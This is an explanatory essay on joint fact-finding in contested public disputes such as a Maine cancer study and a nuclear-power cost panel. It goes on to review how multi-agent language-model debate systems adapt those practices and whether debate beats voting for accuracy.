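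They found it hard even to choose a question. Some members wanted to know whether the towns had more cancer than the rest of Maine, and others wanted to know what was causing it. They settled on the first question, partly because a member trained in epidemiology, who represented groups that wanted to study causes, helped persuade those groups to accept it. Several candidates to lead the study had failed to disclose information relevant to their neutrality, but the members eventually found an epidemiologist they all trusted.

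The members could not agree on what the results meant, and neither could the outside reviewers to whom they sent the study. Karl and colleagues do not report the figures, but small numbers of cases make any study of this kind difficult. If a town would normally have 10 cases of some cancer over a given period, chance alone will produce 15 or more about one time in twelve. A researcher who checks twenty such cancers should expect one or two to look at least 50% too common, even if nothing is wrong.

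Nine of the ten members of the technical subcommittee endorsed its report, and the tenth attached a letter of objection. The facilitators wrote the first draft of the coalition's final report, which gave a range of interpretations where members could not agree on the wording. The final report went to every household in the four towns as a newsletter. The coalition never established whether the area had a cancer cluster or whether the mill was to blame, but its work led to free health screening, efforts to reduce smoking, and subsidies for detecting and reducing radioactive radon gas in homes. A successor group continued to work on public health.

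Karl and colleagues count this as a success. The coalition got people talking and may have prevented some illness, but it did not answer the question that had divided the towns. It deserves credit for admitting this rather than claiming a unanimous verdict, which would have been false because reviewers were split and one member dissented.

### Nuclear power

The Keystone Center, an American nonprofit, tried joint fact-finding on the national dispute over nuclear power. It spent about a year with 27 people, including nuclear executives, environmental and consumer advocates, and current and former regulators. The group consulted experts and built its own cost model. Its conclusions appear in the center's *Nuclear Power Joint Fact-Finding* (2007).

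Industry representatives and critics agreed that electricity from new American reactors would probably cost between 8 and 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, including all costs from construction to dismantling. Construction accounted for more than half of this. The industry's representatives accepted the estimate even though it was well above many figures from reactor vendors and the government. The critics accepted that American plants were safer than before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Both sides agreed that spent fuel should be buried deep underground and that reprocessing it would not be economical in the foreseeable future.

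The participants agreed that for new reactors to prevent a billion tons of carbon emissions a year, the nuclear industry would have to return at once to its fastest historical pace of construction and keep it up for 50 years. But some thought the industry could achieve a substantial part of that, while others expected little growth or even decline. They also disagreed about whether the regulator's methods could show that plants met its safety goal, and whether security was adequate. The security question was harder to settle because only some participants had clearance to see the details.

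These findings are useful, and the report discloses the disagreements. But a signature doesn't show that a participant accepted every finding, because participants promised only to "generally support" the whole package. They also spoke for themselves, not their employers.

Accounts of the shared report emphasized different findings. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group that had helped pay for the project and had a representative on the panel, announced the results in *The Keystone Report on Nuclear Energy* (2007). It led with safer plants, the advantage that climate policy would give nuclear power, and options for managing used fuel. The environmental magazine Grist instead quoted the line that "the power isn't cheap". It also reported that Jim Harding, who had been responsible for the panel's economic analysis, had within a year raised his own estimate to between 12 and 17 cents.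 The panel had warned that construction costs were climbing, but its agreed range was soon out of date.

### Can shared facts make a dispute worse?

Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that efforts to establish shared facts often start in the wrong place. Nature is so complicated that competent researchers can produce many true findings, and nobody can combine them all into one complete picture. People must choose among these findings, and their choices depend partly on their values. Each side can therefore build a sound scientific case, a condition he calls an "excess of objectivity", and more research gives both sides more findings to choose from.

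Sarewitz gives the example of an experiment that measured ocean warming by timing sound waves over long distances. Oceanographers wanted the data, but biologists feared that the noise would harm whales. An official scientific review could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took this as permission to go ahead, while the biologists took it as support for their opposition. Sarewitz suggests that scientists' disciplines are connected to their values. If so, choosing experts without financial conflicts of interest will not make a panel neutral.

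He also argues that uncertainty tends to grow with the political stakes. For more than a decade, government-sponsored researchers at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, estimated that water flowed through the rock at 0.1 to 1 millimeter a year. Outside reviewers pressed for a tunnel so that researchers could sample the rock directly. The samples contained traces from atmospheric nuclear tests, which suggested that water had traveled 300 meters down in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then put the likely range at 1 to 30 millimeters a year. Later attempts to repeat the analysis gave inconsistent results.

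Sarewitz concludes that politics should settle conflicts over values first, and that science can then help achieve the chosen goals. He half-seriously proposes a "quiet period" during which anyone who makes a scientific claim in a public debate must also state their values and interests. He cites a newspaper's unofficial recount of the 2000 presidential election, which showed that either candidate could have won Florida, depending on the rule for deciding which ballots were valid. Better counting could not settle which rule to use. The courts ended the dispute, and most people accepted the result.

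Practitioners of joint fact-finding accept much of his diagnosis. Karl and colleagues deny that science is free of value judgments or can predict with certainty. But from this they conclude that scientists, officials and affected people should work through facts and values together, from the first question to the final recommendation. The MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Joint Fact-Finding* claims only that the parties will understand the situation better, though they may still disagree.

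The cases give each side some support. In San Jose, the parties agreed on goals before the experts compared the options, which is close to the order Sarewitz recommends, though they did both within a single process. In Maine, the parties never agreed on the study's purpose, and its results settled little. Yucca Mountain is weaker evidence for Sarewitz than he suggests. The wider range made the political dispute harder to close, but the narrow range had probably been overconfident. If so, the critics who forced researchers to admit more uncertainty made the account better calibrated.

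His objection is strongest when people expect facts to choose a policy for them, and weaker when they still need facts to understand their options. The Keystone participants, for example, could not have weighed nuclear power sensibly against the alternatives without some idea of its cost. But Ruell, Burkardt and Clark (2010) warn in *Resolving Disputes over Science in Natural Resource Agency Decisionmaking* that disagreements often continue after the scientific dispute is over, because it was part of a larger conflict over values and interests.

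### Who gets a seat

Ozawa (1988) observes in *Consensual Procedures and the Role of Science in Public Decision Making* that wealthier parties often have more access to expertise. A company may employ scientists, while a neighborhood group relies on volunteers. A joint inquiry can narrow this gap by giving both sides the same experts and requiring them to explain their reasoning.

The CAO reports such a case from Mongolia, where nomadic herders complained about the Oyu Tolgoi copper and gold mine. The herders, the local government and the company chose the experts together and negotiated their instructions. The CAO trained the parties in the method. One study examined three water sources, and another traced how herding families' livelihoods had changed over a decade and how much of the change was due to the mine. The parties signed final agreements in May 2017. The CAO credits the studies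 with narrowing the dispute, though it had run the process it was judging.

Money remains a problem, because the richer party often pays. In San Jose, the project's sponsors paid the facilitators, but a contract made the facilitators answerable to the whole group. This gives the other side some protection, though facilitators who depend on such work may still be reluctant to upset sponsors who could hire them again. Nine of the Keystone project's eleven funders were power companies, a reactor manufacturer or the industry's association. The unflattering cost estimate is some evidence that they did not control the findings, but their money may have influenced which questions the panel asked.

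Organizers can also leave out the people with the most at stake when they choose participants. The Keystone panel discussed Yucca Mountain at length, yet none of its 27 members was listed as representing Nevada or a community next to a reactor. Letting participants select themselves does not solve this problem, because people who don't know about an inquiry or don't have time for it will not volunteer.

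A seat can also give too much power to a party that benefits from delay. Ozawa recounts that the American tobacco industry's research council gave $64 million to 413 scientists between 1954 and 1980, while the industry disputed the evidence that smoking causes disease. If public health officials had needed the industry's consent to every question and expert, they might have waited even longer to act. Ozawa also notes that scientific argument sometimes protects a public agency against a wealthy opponent, since courts tend to defer to an agency with a reasonable scientific case. Replacing that argument with negotiation could therefore weaken the agency.

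### How good is the evidence?

Much of the evidence comes from people who practice or teach the method. Susskind founded the institute that facilitated the Maine case, and he coauthored the account that presents it as a success. That account relies on a chapter coauthored by Patrick Field, who was the institute's managing director by 2007. The same authors' account of San Jose draws on a master's thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Susskind was a professor. He also supervised Ozawa's doctoral thesis. Insiders can describe details that others would miss, but they have reasons to write about projects that went well and to define success generously.

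Few studies compare joint processes with ordinary procedures. Ozawa studied three real negotiations, about an incinerator, wood-stove emissions and fishing rights, and compared them with imagined versions of the same decisions under ordinary procedures. She used imagined versions because it is hard to find two real disputes that differ only in method. Her comparison offers an explanation of how a joint process might help, but no measure of how much it did.

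Beierle and Cayford coded 239 published case studies of public involvement in environmental decisions for more than 100 attributes. This is a much broader base than three success stories, but it covers many procedures besides joint fact-finding and leaves out unpublished cases. Fisher and Sablan (2018), in *Evaluating Environmental Conflict Resolution*, review evaluations from more than four decades. According to an earlier study, *Environmental Conflict Resolution*, most of what researchers know about the conditions for success comes from individual cases, small comparisons and practitioners' experience. The evidence shows that opponents can sometimes produce findings together and use them, but not how often they would have done worse with a good independent study.

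### Why acceptance matters

In the adversarial collaborations on consciousness and political rigidity, researchers chose questions that would test their theories, whereas in joint fact-finding, the people who will live with a decision help choose the questions. They may know things that the experts don't, such as where a herd drinks in a dry year, and they can object when a study measures something easy that is no use to them. As the coalition in Maine shows, however, people who need different answers may struggle to agree on a single study.

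Joint fact-finding aims to produce findings that people accept, as well as accurate ones. Psychologists can build on a sound result even if one camp rejects it, but a town can't do much with a water study that half its residents refuse to believe. Ruell and colleagues cite research that found people trust scientific information more when they have helped to obtain or process it.

That trust is useful, but it is weak evidence that a finding is true. People may accept a result because they checked the work, or because they like the facilitator and are tired of meetings. Industry and its critics both supported the Keystone panel's cost range, but within a year the person responsible for the analysis considered the range too low. To judge whether such a finding is accurate, an outsider still has to look at the measurements and assumptions behind it.

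## How are these practices turned into procedures for AI agents?

To adapt these practices for AI agents, a designer has to turn what scientists, facilitators and arbiters do into prompts for the agents and rules about who reads what and when. Much of the groundwork comes from multi-agent debate, in which agents answer a question, read one another's answers and respond over one or more rounds. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies that describe 151 designs. Most deal with questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and many end in a vote. A vote on a contested question such as rent control would tell the reader very little, so an account of one needs more steps.

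### A general procedure

The steps below combine adversarial collaboration, joint fact-finding and multi-agent debate. There is no standard version, and each step involves choices that can change the result.

1. Assign positions. The rent-control panel had two advocates, but a designer can add other positions, such as controls on older buildings only, and can run all the agents on one model or on several. It helps to record what each agent would answer without an assignment, so that anyone can check later whether the argument changed anything.

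2. Gather evidence. Agents can rely on what their model learned in training, or they can search for documents. Agents that share one collection argue about the same studies. Agents that search separately may each find something the other missed, but they must then exchange documents so that each can check the other's claims.

3. Write opening cases. Each advocate sets out its position and sources, and ideally names a finding that would change its conclusion. The advocates can write simultaneously or in turn. Whoever goes first may set the terms for everyone else.

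4. Exchange criticism. The designer decides how hostile the replies should be, whether agents see full arguments or summaries, and whether they may concede. An agent that may not concede will go on defending a claim after its opponent has refuted it, while an agent that may concede can give in without a good reason.

5. List points of agreement and cruxes. The advocates can write this list together, or an agent outside the argument can write it and ask them to confirm it. This is also the time to separate disputes over facts from disputes over values and definitions.

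6. Draft the account. A separate synthesizer can do this, though its model may have a slant of its own, or the advocates can take turns.

7. Let each side object. As in the single-text method, the advocates all criticize one draft. The designer decides whether an advocate can block a sentence or only attach a dissent. A power to block creates pressure for vague wording, which a dissent avoids.

8. Finalize. The synthesizer or a human editor makes the last changes and leaves the unresolved disputes visible. The process can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the advocates have no new objections, or when the budget runs out.

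Some of these choices are far more common than others. In a review of existing designs, Motger and colleagues found that 81.5% ran all the agents in a debate on the same model, and that more than half gave agents no particular viewpoint or expertise. Only 6.0% let agents consult outside sources such as documents or databases. A judge appeared in 38.4% of the designs and a summarizer in 21.9%, but only 3.3% had an editor to compose or refine the final response. Motger and colleagues conclude that researchers settled on the usual pattern by convention, without comparing it systematically with the alternatives. Their searches ended in July 2025, so newer systems may differ.

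Speaking order is a neglected design choice. Some systems randomize it, and one that detects fake news makes the prosecution and the defense swap sides between rounds. Swapping is an easy way to find out whether a case is strong or merely had the better advocate.

### Three published systems

Three systems show how designers have combined these choices. *SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024) describes a debate between two agents with a human moderator. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025) describes MACI, which adds automatic control over the evidence and the length of the debate. *DOVA* (Shen and Shen, 2026) describes a research assistant that can stage a debate when a user asks it to evaluate something.

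| Choice | SocraSynth | MACI | DOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | For and against, on subtopics the agents agree on | Each agent's own first answer, or an assigned political slant | "Bull" for, "Bear" against |
| Models | One or two | Two | One |
| Evidence | Mainly what the models already know | Passages that meet a quality threshold | Searches of the web, research papers and code |
| Contentiousness | Starts at 0.9 and falls every round | Starts between 0.7 and 0.9 and falls when progress stalls | No setting |
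| Stopping rule | Contentiousness reaches 0.1, or arguments stop improving | Progress stalls and the agents cite enough of the same evidence | Two rounds by default |
| Result | Closing statements, sometimes joint recommendations | Probabilities and a list of what to find out next | Summary, strengths, concerns and a confidence score |

Chang demonstrates SocraSynth with a debate on whether to regulate the use of language models in academic research. Two GPT-4 agents propose themes and narrow a list of ten to five that both sides can argue about, such as whether privacy rules would shut out smaller research groups. Parties to a joint inquiry agree on its questions in a similar way. After three to five rounds of argument, each agent writes a closing statement.

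GPT-4 itself and two older models, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003, then score the arguments for "reasonableness." To check whether the order of presentation decided the outcome, Chang had them score the debate twice, with the agents' roles reversed the second time. According to the article, the agent in favor of regulation won every time, but one judge's scores in the second test were tied at 38.

Chang argues that two agents are very unlikely to agree on a false premise. That would be true of agents whose errors were independent, but these two ran on the same model. Their agreement may be little more evidence than one agent's answer, just as two analyses of the same data counted as one study in the reading-program example.

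### How contentious should the agents be?

SocraSynth uses a number, called contentiousness, to set how hard an agent argues. Chang asked GPT-4 about gene editing at several levels. At 0.9, the model stressed the dangers and wrote that gene editing "should NOT be allowed". At 0.5, it gave equal weight to benefits and risks. At 0, it called gene editing a "groundbreaking advance" and urged people to adopt it.

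The standard schedule starts at 0.9 and divides the level by 1.2 after each round, so it reaches 0.3 after six rounds. The schedule is meant to make agents look hard for objections first and then work toward a proposal. Kahneman and Hertwig had no such schedule, and both still wanted to win at the end.

But the gene-editing example shows that the setting can change the verdict as well as the tone, even when the evidence stays the same. Similarly, when the level dropped to 0.3 in the debate on regulation, the agent in favor of regulation began to recommend self-regulation and industry certification, which its opponent had proposed. A reader cannot tell whether the agent conceded because its opponent had better arguments or because of the instruction to be more agreeable.

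Tone and position do not always change together. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 questions about political and social issues. Before the discussion, each agent chose an answer from a list. Before each reply, it was told to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Friendly agents were told to seek common ground, and hostile ones to stress-test the other's position.

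The instructions strongly affected how much agreement the agents reported. Depending on the mix of models, agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. Yet Qian found that more than 90% of the agents' last answers matched their first in every type of group.

The two results differ partly because Qian's agents had committed to an answer at the start, while Chang changed the setting for a model that had not committed to one. The models were also more than two years apart. Both results are reason not to treat a friendlier conversation as progress toward the truth. A designer can guard against this mistake by giving every agent the same neutral instruction before recording its final position, and by comparing that position with its first answer.

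### Controlling the evidence as well as the tone

Chang and Chang argue that a procedure needs separate controls for how agents behave and what evidence they may use. MACI therefore has two "dials". One sets contentiousness, which typically falls from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.5 and sometimes 0.3. The other sets a minimum quality for evidence and arguments, and this minimum rises during the debate.

After each round, MACI checks whether the agents are still making progress. It measures how far apart their probabilities are, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answer in common), and how much their evidence overlaps. If two agents each cite four passages and have two in common, they cite six different passages in total, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. By default, the overlap must be at least 0.30 before the agents can stop. This requirement helps distinguish agents that have examined the same evidence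 from agents that happen to agree for unrelated reasons.

In a test on 1,500 medical cases, models had to name a disease from a list of symptoms. MACI's first choice was correct in 77.8% of cases, compared with 74.1% for a debate with a fixed level of contentiousness. Accuracy fell to 73.9% with contentiousness kept high throughout, 71.8% with it kept low, and 72.6% without the evidence threshold. So adjusting contentiousness and setting an evidence threshold both seem to have helped, at least with the models of the time, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. MACI's debates used 2.7 times as much text as a single model's answer.

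These cases had a known diagnosis, which most contested questions lack. The disagreements were also milder than they looked. In one example, GPT-4o gave dengue fever a 60% probability, while Gemini gave "viral infection" 60%. Their disagreement scored 0.56, although dengue is a viral infection. Over the next two rounds, Gemini became more specific and the score fell to 0.02. In a medical example from SocraSynth, Google's Bard diagnosed jaundice and GPT-4 diagnosed hepatitis, a common cause of jaundice. Bard then accepted the more specific answer. Debate was useful in both cases, but the agents had never rejected each other's conclusions as Latham and Erez did.

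MACI's score for evidence "quality" measures how closely the cited passages match a target profile for the task. A badly designed study on exactly the right subject could therefore score well. Only the separate score for argument quality, which another language model assigns, could then reflect the flaw.

Chang and Chang also tried the system on 619 news articles about political scandals, which Democrats and Republicans had rated for bias. Two agents began with opposing partisan views and had to agree on a rating. On a scale from −2 to +2, MACI's ratings were on average 0.12 from the center, compared with 0.38 for a debate without the schedule and 0.51 for the average of the two parties' ratings.

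The researchers treat this as a reduction in bias, but the measure is valid only if the correct answer is always zero. A system that rated every article as perfectly neutral would get the best possible score, even if some articles were plainly slanted. The test shows that MACI can bring opposing agents to the middle, but not whether the middle is accurate.

Chang and Chang prove that, under certain assumptions, disagreement between the agents will not grow and the debate will end, but both could also happen if the agents converged on a mistake.

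One of MACI's best features is that it identifies information that could help resolve the remaining uncertainty. In the dengue case, it listed questions to ask about travel and bleeding, and blood tests that could distinguish dengue from similar diseases. An account of rent control could likewise end by naming the figures needed to settle the dispute over supply.

### Who gets the last word?

DOVA's debates are simpler. The Bull agent argues in favor, the Bear agent reads the argument and replies, and they repeat this once. A synthesis step then lists Bull's points that Bear failed to rebut, which Shen and Shen call "surviving strengths", and Bear's points that Bull failed to address, which they call "validated concerns".

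Bear has an advantage because it always speaks last. If Bear raises a new objection in its final reply, Bull can't respond. Unless the synthesis step accounts for this, it will list the objection as a validated concern even if Bull could have easily refuted it. Courts and debating competitions often forbid new arguments at the end, and a designer could add a similar rule here. The designer could also run the debate a second time with Bear going first.

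Shen and Shen report that removing collaboration between agents would lower DOVA's confidence score from 0.82 to 0.68. According to a note to the results, they expected these values from their analysis of the system's structure and did not measure them. The confidence score is also the model's assessment of its own work, so even a measured increase would not show that the answers were more accurate.

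As published, none of the three systems has a step in which the advocates object to a finished draft. SocraSynth keeps two closing statements, MACI combines probabilities, and DOVA ends with the synthesis. The omission matters for contested questions because an advocate may be the only participant with a reason to notice that the draft has weakened that advocate's best argument.

### Language models as assistants to rival scientists

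Language models can also help human adversaries instead of replacing them. Barbara Mellers, who had arbitrated between Kahneman and Hertwig, led such a project on how people perceive minorities. People who see a crowd of faces tend to overestimate how many belong to the smaller group. The adversaries disagreed about whether people overestimate even more when that group is also a minority in their society.

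In a 2022 study by Rasha Kardosh, Asael Sklar and colleagues, White American participants saw displays in which either Black or White faces were a 25% minority. They overestimated the minority's share more when the minority was Black. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) explain that people notice and remember rare things, which makes members of minorities more salient.

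In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) proposed a simpler explanation, which was that the faces had appeared on a white background, where darker faces stand out. They repeated the experiment with 199 participants, using a white background in one version and a black background in the other, and found that the pattern depended on the background. A similar pattern appeared with light and dark gray circles, which carry no social information.

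The two camps then worked together, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Language models extracted and organized the rival claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities.

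Varying both helps separate the effect of brightness from that of minority status. For the White Americans in the original study, Black faces were darker and also belonged to a minority in their society, so either could have produced the result. If only brightness mattered, the overestimate would depend on the faces in the display and not on who lives near the participant. In the experiments, people overestimated minorities in general, and did so even more when the minority in the display was also a minority in their community. That supports the original claim, though it does not rule out an additional effect of brightness.

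All four critics who had proposed the brightness explanation co-authored the paper. After seeing the results, the two camps became closer in their confidence in the key hypotheses. Such movement was far from universal in the projects Isch and colleagues surveyed.

Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with adversarial collaboration without AI, so it is unknown how much AI contributed. The experiments alone could explain why the camps moved closer. The most plausible benefit of using AI is that a model can do the tedious work of sorting through years of critiques and replies, and write a first draft for both sides to correct.

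The researchers also suggest that a model can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. It may seem fairer because the model has no career invested in either theory, but models can have their own biases, and whoever extracts the claims has some influence over what the dispute is about. Here the two camps could correct the model's work, but a panel made up only of agents would include nobody from either camp to do this.

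### Agents that choose experiments

*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026) gave the adversaries' role to agents as well. The agents represented three theories of how people learn categories. In the generalized context model (GCM), people compare a new object with examples they remember. In RULEX, they learn a simple rule and memorize the exceptions. In SUSTAIN, they group similar objects into clusters and add a new cluster when an object fits none of them.

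A language model first turns each theory into a computer program that predicts what people will do. The system finds where the programs' predictions differ, and the agents use that information to propose experiments. The system then discards proposals with structural faults and chooses the remaining experiment with the highest expected information gain.

Expected information gain is the amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose that there are just two theories, A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The uncertainty, in bits, is:

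H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty is 1 bit when both theories are equally probable and 0 when one of them is certain. The expected gain is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty afterward, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

For example, suppose people have learned to sort drawings of insects into two groups, and a researcher wants to show one of these people a new drawing, chosen from three. The two theories are equally probable. The table shows the probability, under each theory, that the person will put each insect in the first group.

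| Drawing | Theory A | Theory B | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped insect | 80% | 80% | 0 bits |
| Spotted insect | 90% | 50% | 0.15 bits |
| Winged insect | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

The striped insect is useless, because both theories predict the same thing. With the spotted insect, there is a 70% chance that the person will choose the first group, which would raise the probability of A to 64% and leave 0.94 bits of uncertainty. There is a 30% chance of the other answer, which would lower A to 17% and leave 0.65 bits. The expected gain is therefore:

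1 − (0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.65) ≈ 0.15 bits

With the winged insect, either answer would raise one theory's probability to 90% and leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty, an information gain of 0.53 bits. The system would therefore choose the winged insect. Hertwig and Kahneman chose one of their phrases about Linda on the same principle.

Once the system has chosen an experiment, it records each theory's predictions, as in the human protocol, before obtaining the results and updating the probabilities of the theories. The agents then interpret the results, criticize their rivals and may revise the details of their own theories before the next cycle. Updating the probabilities also provides a rule for combining several results, which the Cogitate project lacked.

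To test the procedure, Chandramouli and colleagues used simulated participants whose answers came from one of the three theories, so they knew which one the system should identify. In some tests, they made up to 40% of the answers random. The system always identified the correct theory when no answers were random. It still identified GCM at every level of randomness and SUSTAIN at most levels, but it could no longer identify RULEX when more than 10% of answers were random.

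Random answers make any experiment less informative. If 40% of answers were random, theory A's prediction for the winged insect would fall from 90% to 74%, and theory B's would rise from 10% to 26%. The expected information gain would drop from 0.53 to 0.17 bits, so the researcher would need several answers to learn what one would have shown if none were random.

That does not explain why RULEX did so much worse than the others. Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that the model that wrote the programs was better at producing ones that resembled GCM and SUSTAIN. If so, the system sometimes rejected RULEX because the programs represented it poorly. The psychologists who developed RULEX would probably have objected to a program that misrepresented it, but the agent assigned to the theory did not prevent the failure.

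The study is a proof of concept run under favorable conditions, since one of the three theories was always correct. In real disputes, they may all be wrong. The researchers also did not test the system without the arguments between agents, so the rule for choosing experiments may have contributed more to the results than the arguments did. They plan to use more realistic simulations next, and eventually human participants.

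### What text-only designs leave out

Most multi-agent debates produce only text about what somebody already knows. An agent arguing against rent control can find a study of housing supply, but it cannot survey landlords about why they sold their buildings. In the invented dispute over the mine, agents could have pointed out that nobody had taken samples in the dry season, but somebody would still have had to go to the river to collect them. Few of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed let agents consult outside sources, so most agents could not even look for a study that was missing from their model's training data.

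Arguing can help agents find an overlooked fact or a bad inference, but it cannot produce the kind of new result that surprised Hertwig and Kahneman. The minority-salience project could produce one because it recruited human participants. In the categorization study, the researchers generated the results from theories they already had.

Agents also have nothing at stake, unlike Hertwig, who had a theory to defend, or the herders in Mongolia, who had to live with the mine. Designers can use a persona prompt to make an agent argue like a herder, but the agent has no livelihood to lose if the account is wrong. In 94.7% of the designs in the review, agents could use only what was said in the current debate, so they usually had no reputation to protect across debates.

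An agent with no career to defend might admit mistakes more easily, and it will not delay an inquiry for profit, as the tobacco industry did. But it may also give up a good argument too easily, because conceding has no consequences for it.

Some of the missing features are easy to add. The published algorithms for SocraSynth and DOVA have no step in which agents state in advance what would change their conclusions, but one more prompt would add it. A designer can also give the agents search tools, keep a record of their predictions and let them attach dissents. Giving the affected people a say is harder. Tenants and landlords who have not helped choose the questions or check the draft have little reason to accept an account just because two agents argued on their behalf.

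## Does argument between agents make answers more accurate?

Much of the interest in multi-agent debate goes back to an experiment with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from early 2023. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) put the same question to three copies of the model. Each copy answered alone, read the other two answers with their reasoning, and answered again. The copies had no assigned positions to defend. Accuracy rose from 67% for a single copy to about 82% on arithmetic problems, and from 77% to 85% on grade-school word problems.

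The result drew attention partly because the method was easy to try, since researchers only had to prompt each copy to consider the others' answers and didn't need to do any new training. In these tests, debate also beat a vote among copies that had not read one another's answers. The vote scored 69% on arithmetic and 81% on the word problems. But Du and colleagues noticed that the copies usually ended in agreement, sometimes on a wrong answer.

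### A fair comparison

A debate among three agents over two rounds requires six calls to a model. If the debate does better than a single call, the improvement could come from the argument or just from the extra computation, so a fair test gives the alternative method the same amount of computation. One alternative is repeated sampling, in which a model answers the question several times from scratch and the most common answer is used. The answers differ because models choose their words partly at random. A second alternative is self-correction, in which a model rereads and revises its own answer without seeing other agents' answers.

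Voting is harder to beat than it looks. Suppose five agents answer a question independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

Exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309

Exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360

All five right: 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

These add up to about 0.84, so the majority is right 84% of the time before any agent has read another's answer. A debate that ends with 84% accuracy is therefore no more accurate than a majority vote on the first answers.

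The example assumes that the agents err independently. If all five made the same mistakes, the vote would be right only 70% of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy. On a yes-or-no question that each agent has a 40% chance of getting right, the majority of five independent agents would be right about 32% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If independent agents choose it 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a large enough group will almost always pick the right one.

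*Think More or Read More?* (2026) treats the choice between voting and debate as a question of how to spend a fixed budget of text. Agents in a debate use part of the budget to read one another's work, while agents that only vote can use all of it to work on the problem. In the paper's mathematical model, voting therefore does at least as well as debate, unless reading that work lets an agent solve problems it could not have solved alone.

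### Why debate might change nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. Its model is like drawing balls from urns. Suppose each of five agents has an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. To answer, an agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then looks at all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its urn for each.

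On average, 3.5 of the five answers will be right. The expected share of balls for the right answer is then:

(7 + 3.5) ÷ (10 + 5) = 0.7

In any one debate, the share rises to 73% if four of the answers are right and falls to 60% if only two are. But on average these changes cancel out, in this round and every later one, so the expected share stays where it started. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale.

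The group's vote doesn't become more accurate either. After one round the five urns have identical contents, so the agents are more likely than before to be right or wrong together. In this example, a vote after the round would be right about 83% of the time, slightly less often than a vote before it.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. One is that agents count answers without assessing the arguments for them, so an answer backed by a sound argument counts the same as a lucky guess. Another is that each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This holds at the start if all the agents are copies of one model and read everyone's answers. Choi and colleagues extend the result to unequal agents, but the extended result applies to a measure of the whole group's belief, not to each agent's.

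Other researchers have worked out what happens when the assumptions fail. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer tends to rise if confident answers get more weight and confident agents are more often right. It also shows that more varied first answers can raise the chance of success before the debate starts. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), belief in the right answer tends to rise because agents are trained to criticize what they read. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory by Hu and others, in which debate can beat a vote under certain conditions, including that a correct answer is present at the start.

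*When Debate Helps* (2026) points out that an agent in the urn model records how often an answer comes up but has no information about whether it is correct. The theorem therefore applies to agents that respond only to how common an answer is. Experiments are needed to determine how closely real models resemble such agents.

### Debate against voting and self-correction

Choi and colleagues tested five copies each of two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven sets of questions. Averaged over all seven, a single Qwen agent scored 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote on the answers agents gave before debating 76.9%. The figures for Llama were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Voting scored highest for both models, and it used less computation than debate because the agents only had to answer once.

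On simple arithmetic, where Du and colleagues had reported one of their largest gains, Qwen's vote scored 99%. The version of debate closest to theirs scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after five.

Choi and colleagues estimated the best that debate could achieve by using the answer key to fix each agent's answer once it was correct. Qwen's average accuracy then reached 83.6%. Because an answer key isn't available in practice, the researchers also tested rules that don't need one, such as having agents keep any answer that matched the majority. These rules improved on ordinary debate but reached 76.3% at most, still just below the plain vote.

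*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test of five published debate methods on nine sets of questions, using four models. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024. The main comparison was with a single call that instructed the model to think step by step. No debate method significantly beat the single call in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and question set.

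With GPT-4o-mini, Du and colleagues' method scored 75% on competition mathematics, compared with 74% for repeated sampling and 73% for one step-by-step answer. But on exam questions from many subjects, it scored 75%, compared with 82% for repeated sampling.

The debates corrected many wrong answers, but some methods also overturned many right ones. Zhang and colleagues illustrate how a group can change its answer without anyone finding a mistake. In their example, three agents had to name the feeling of someone having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading one another's answers, all three switched, so the majority answer changed from "pleasure" to "laughter".

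In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) isolated the effect of discussion by comparing the same agents' votes before and after it. They formed groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the older Mistral 7B, and had them debate for two rounds. On common-sense questions, the vote became less accurate in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. It also became less accurate in seven groups on exam questions, but improved in six on grade-school mathematics.

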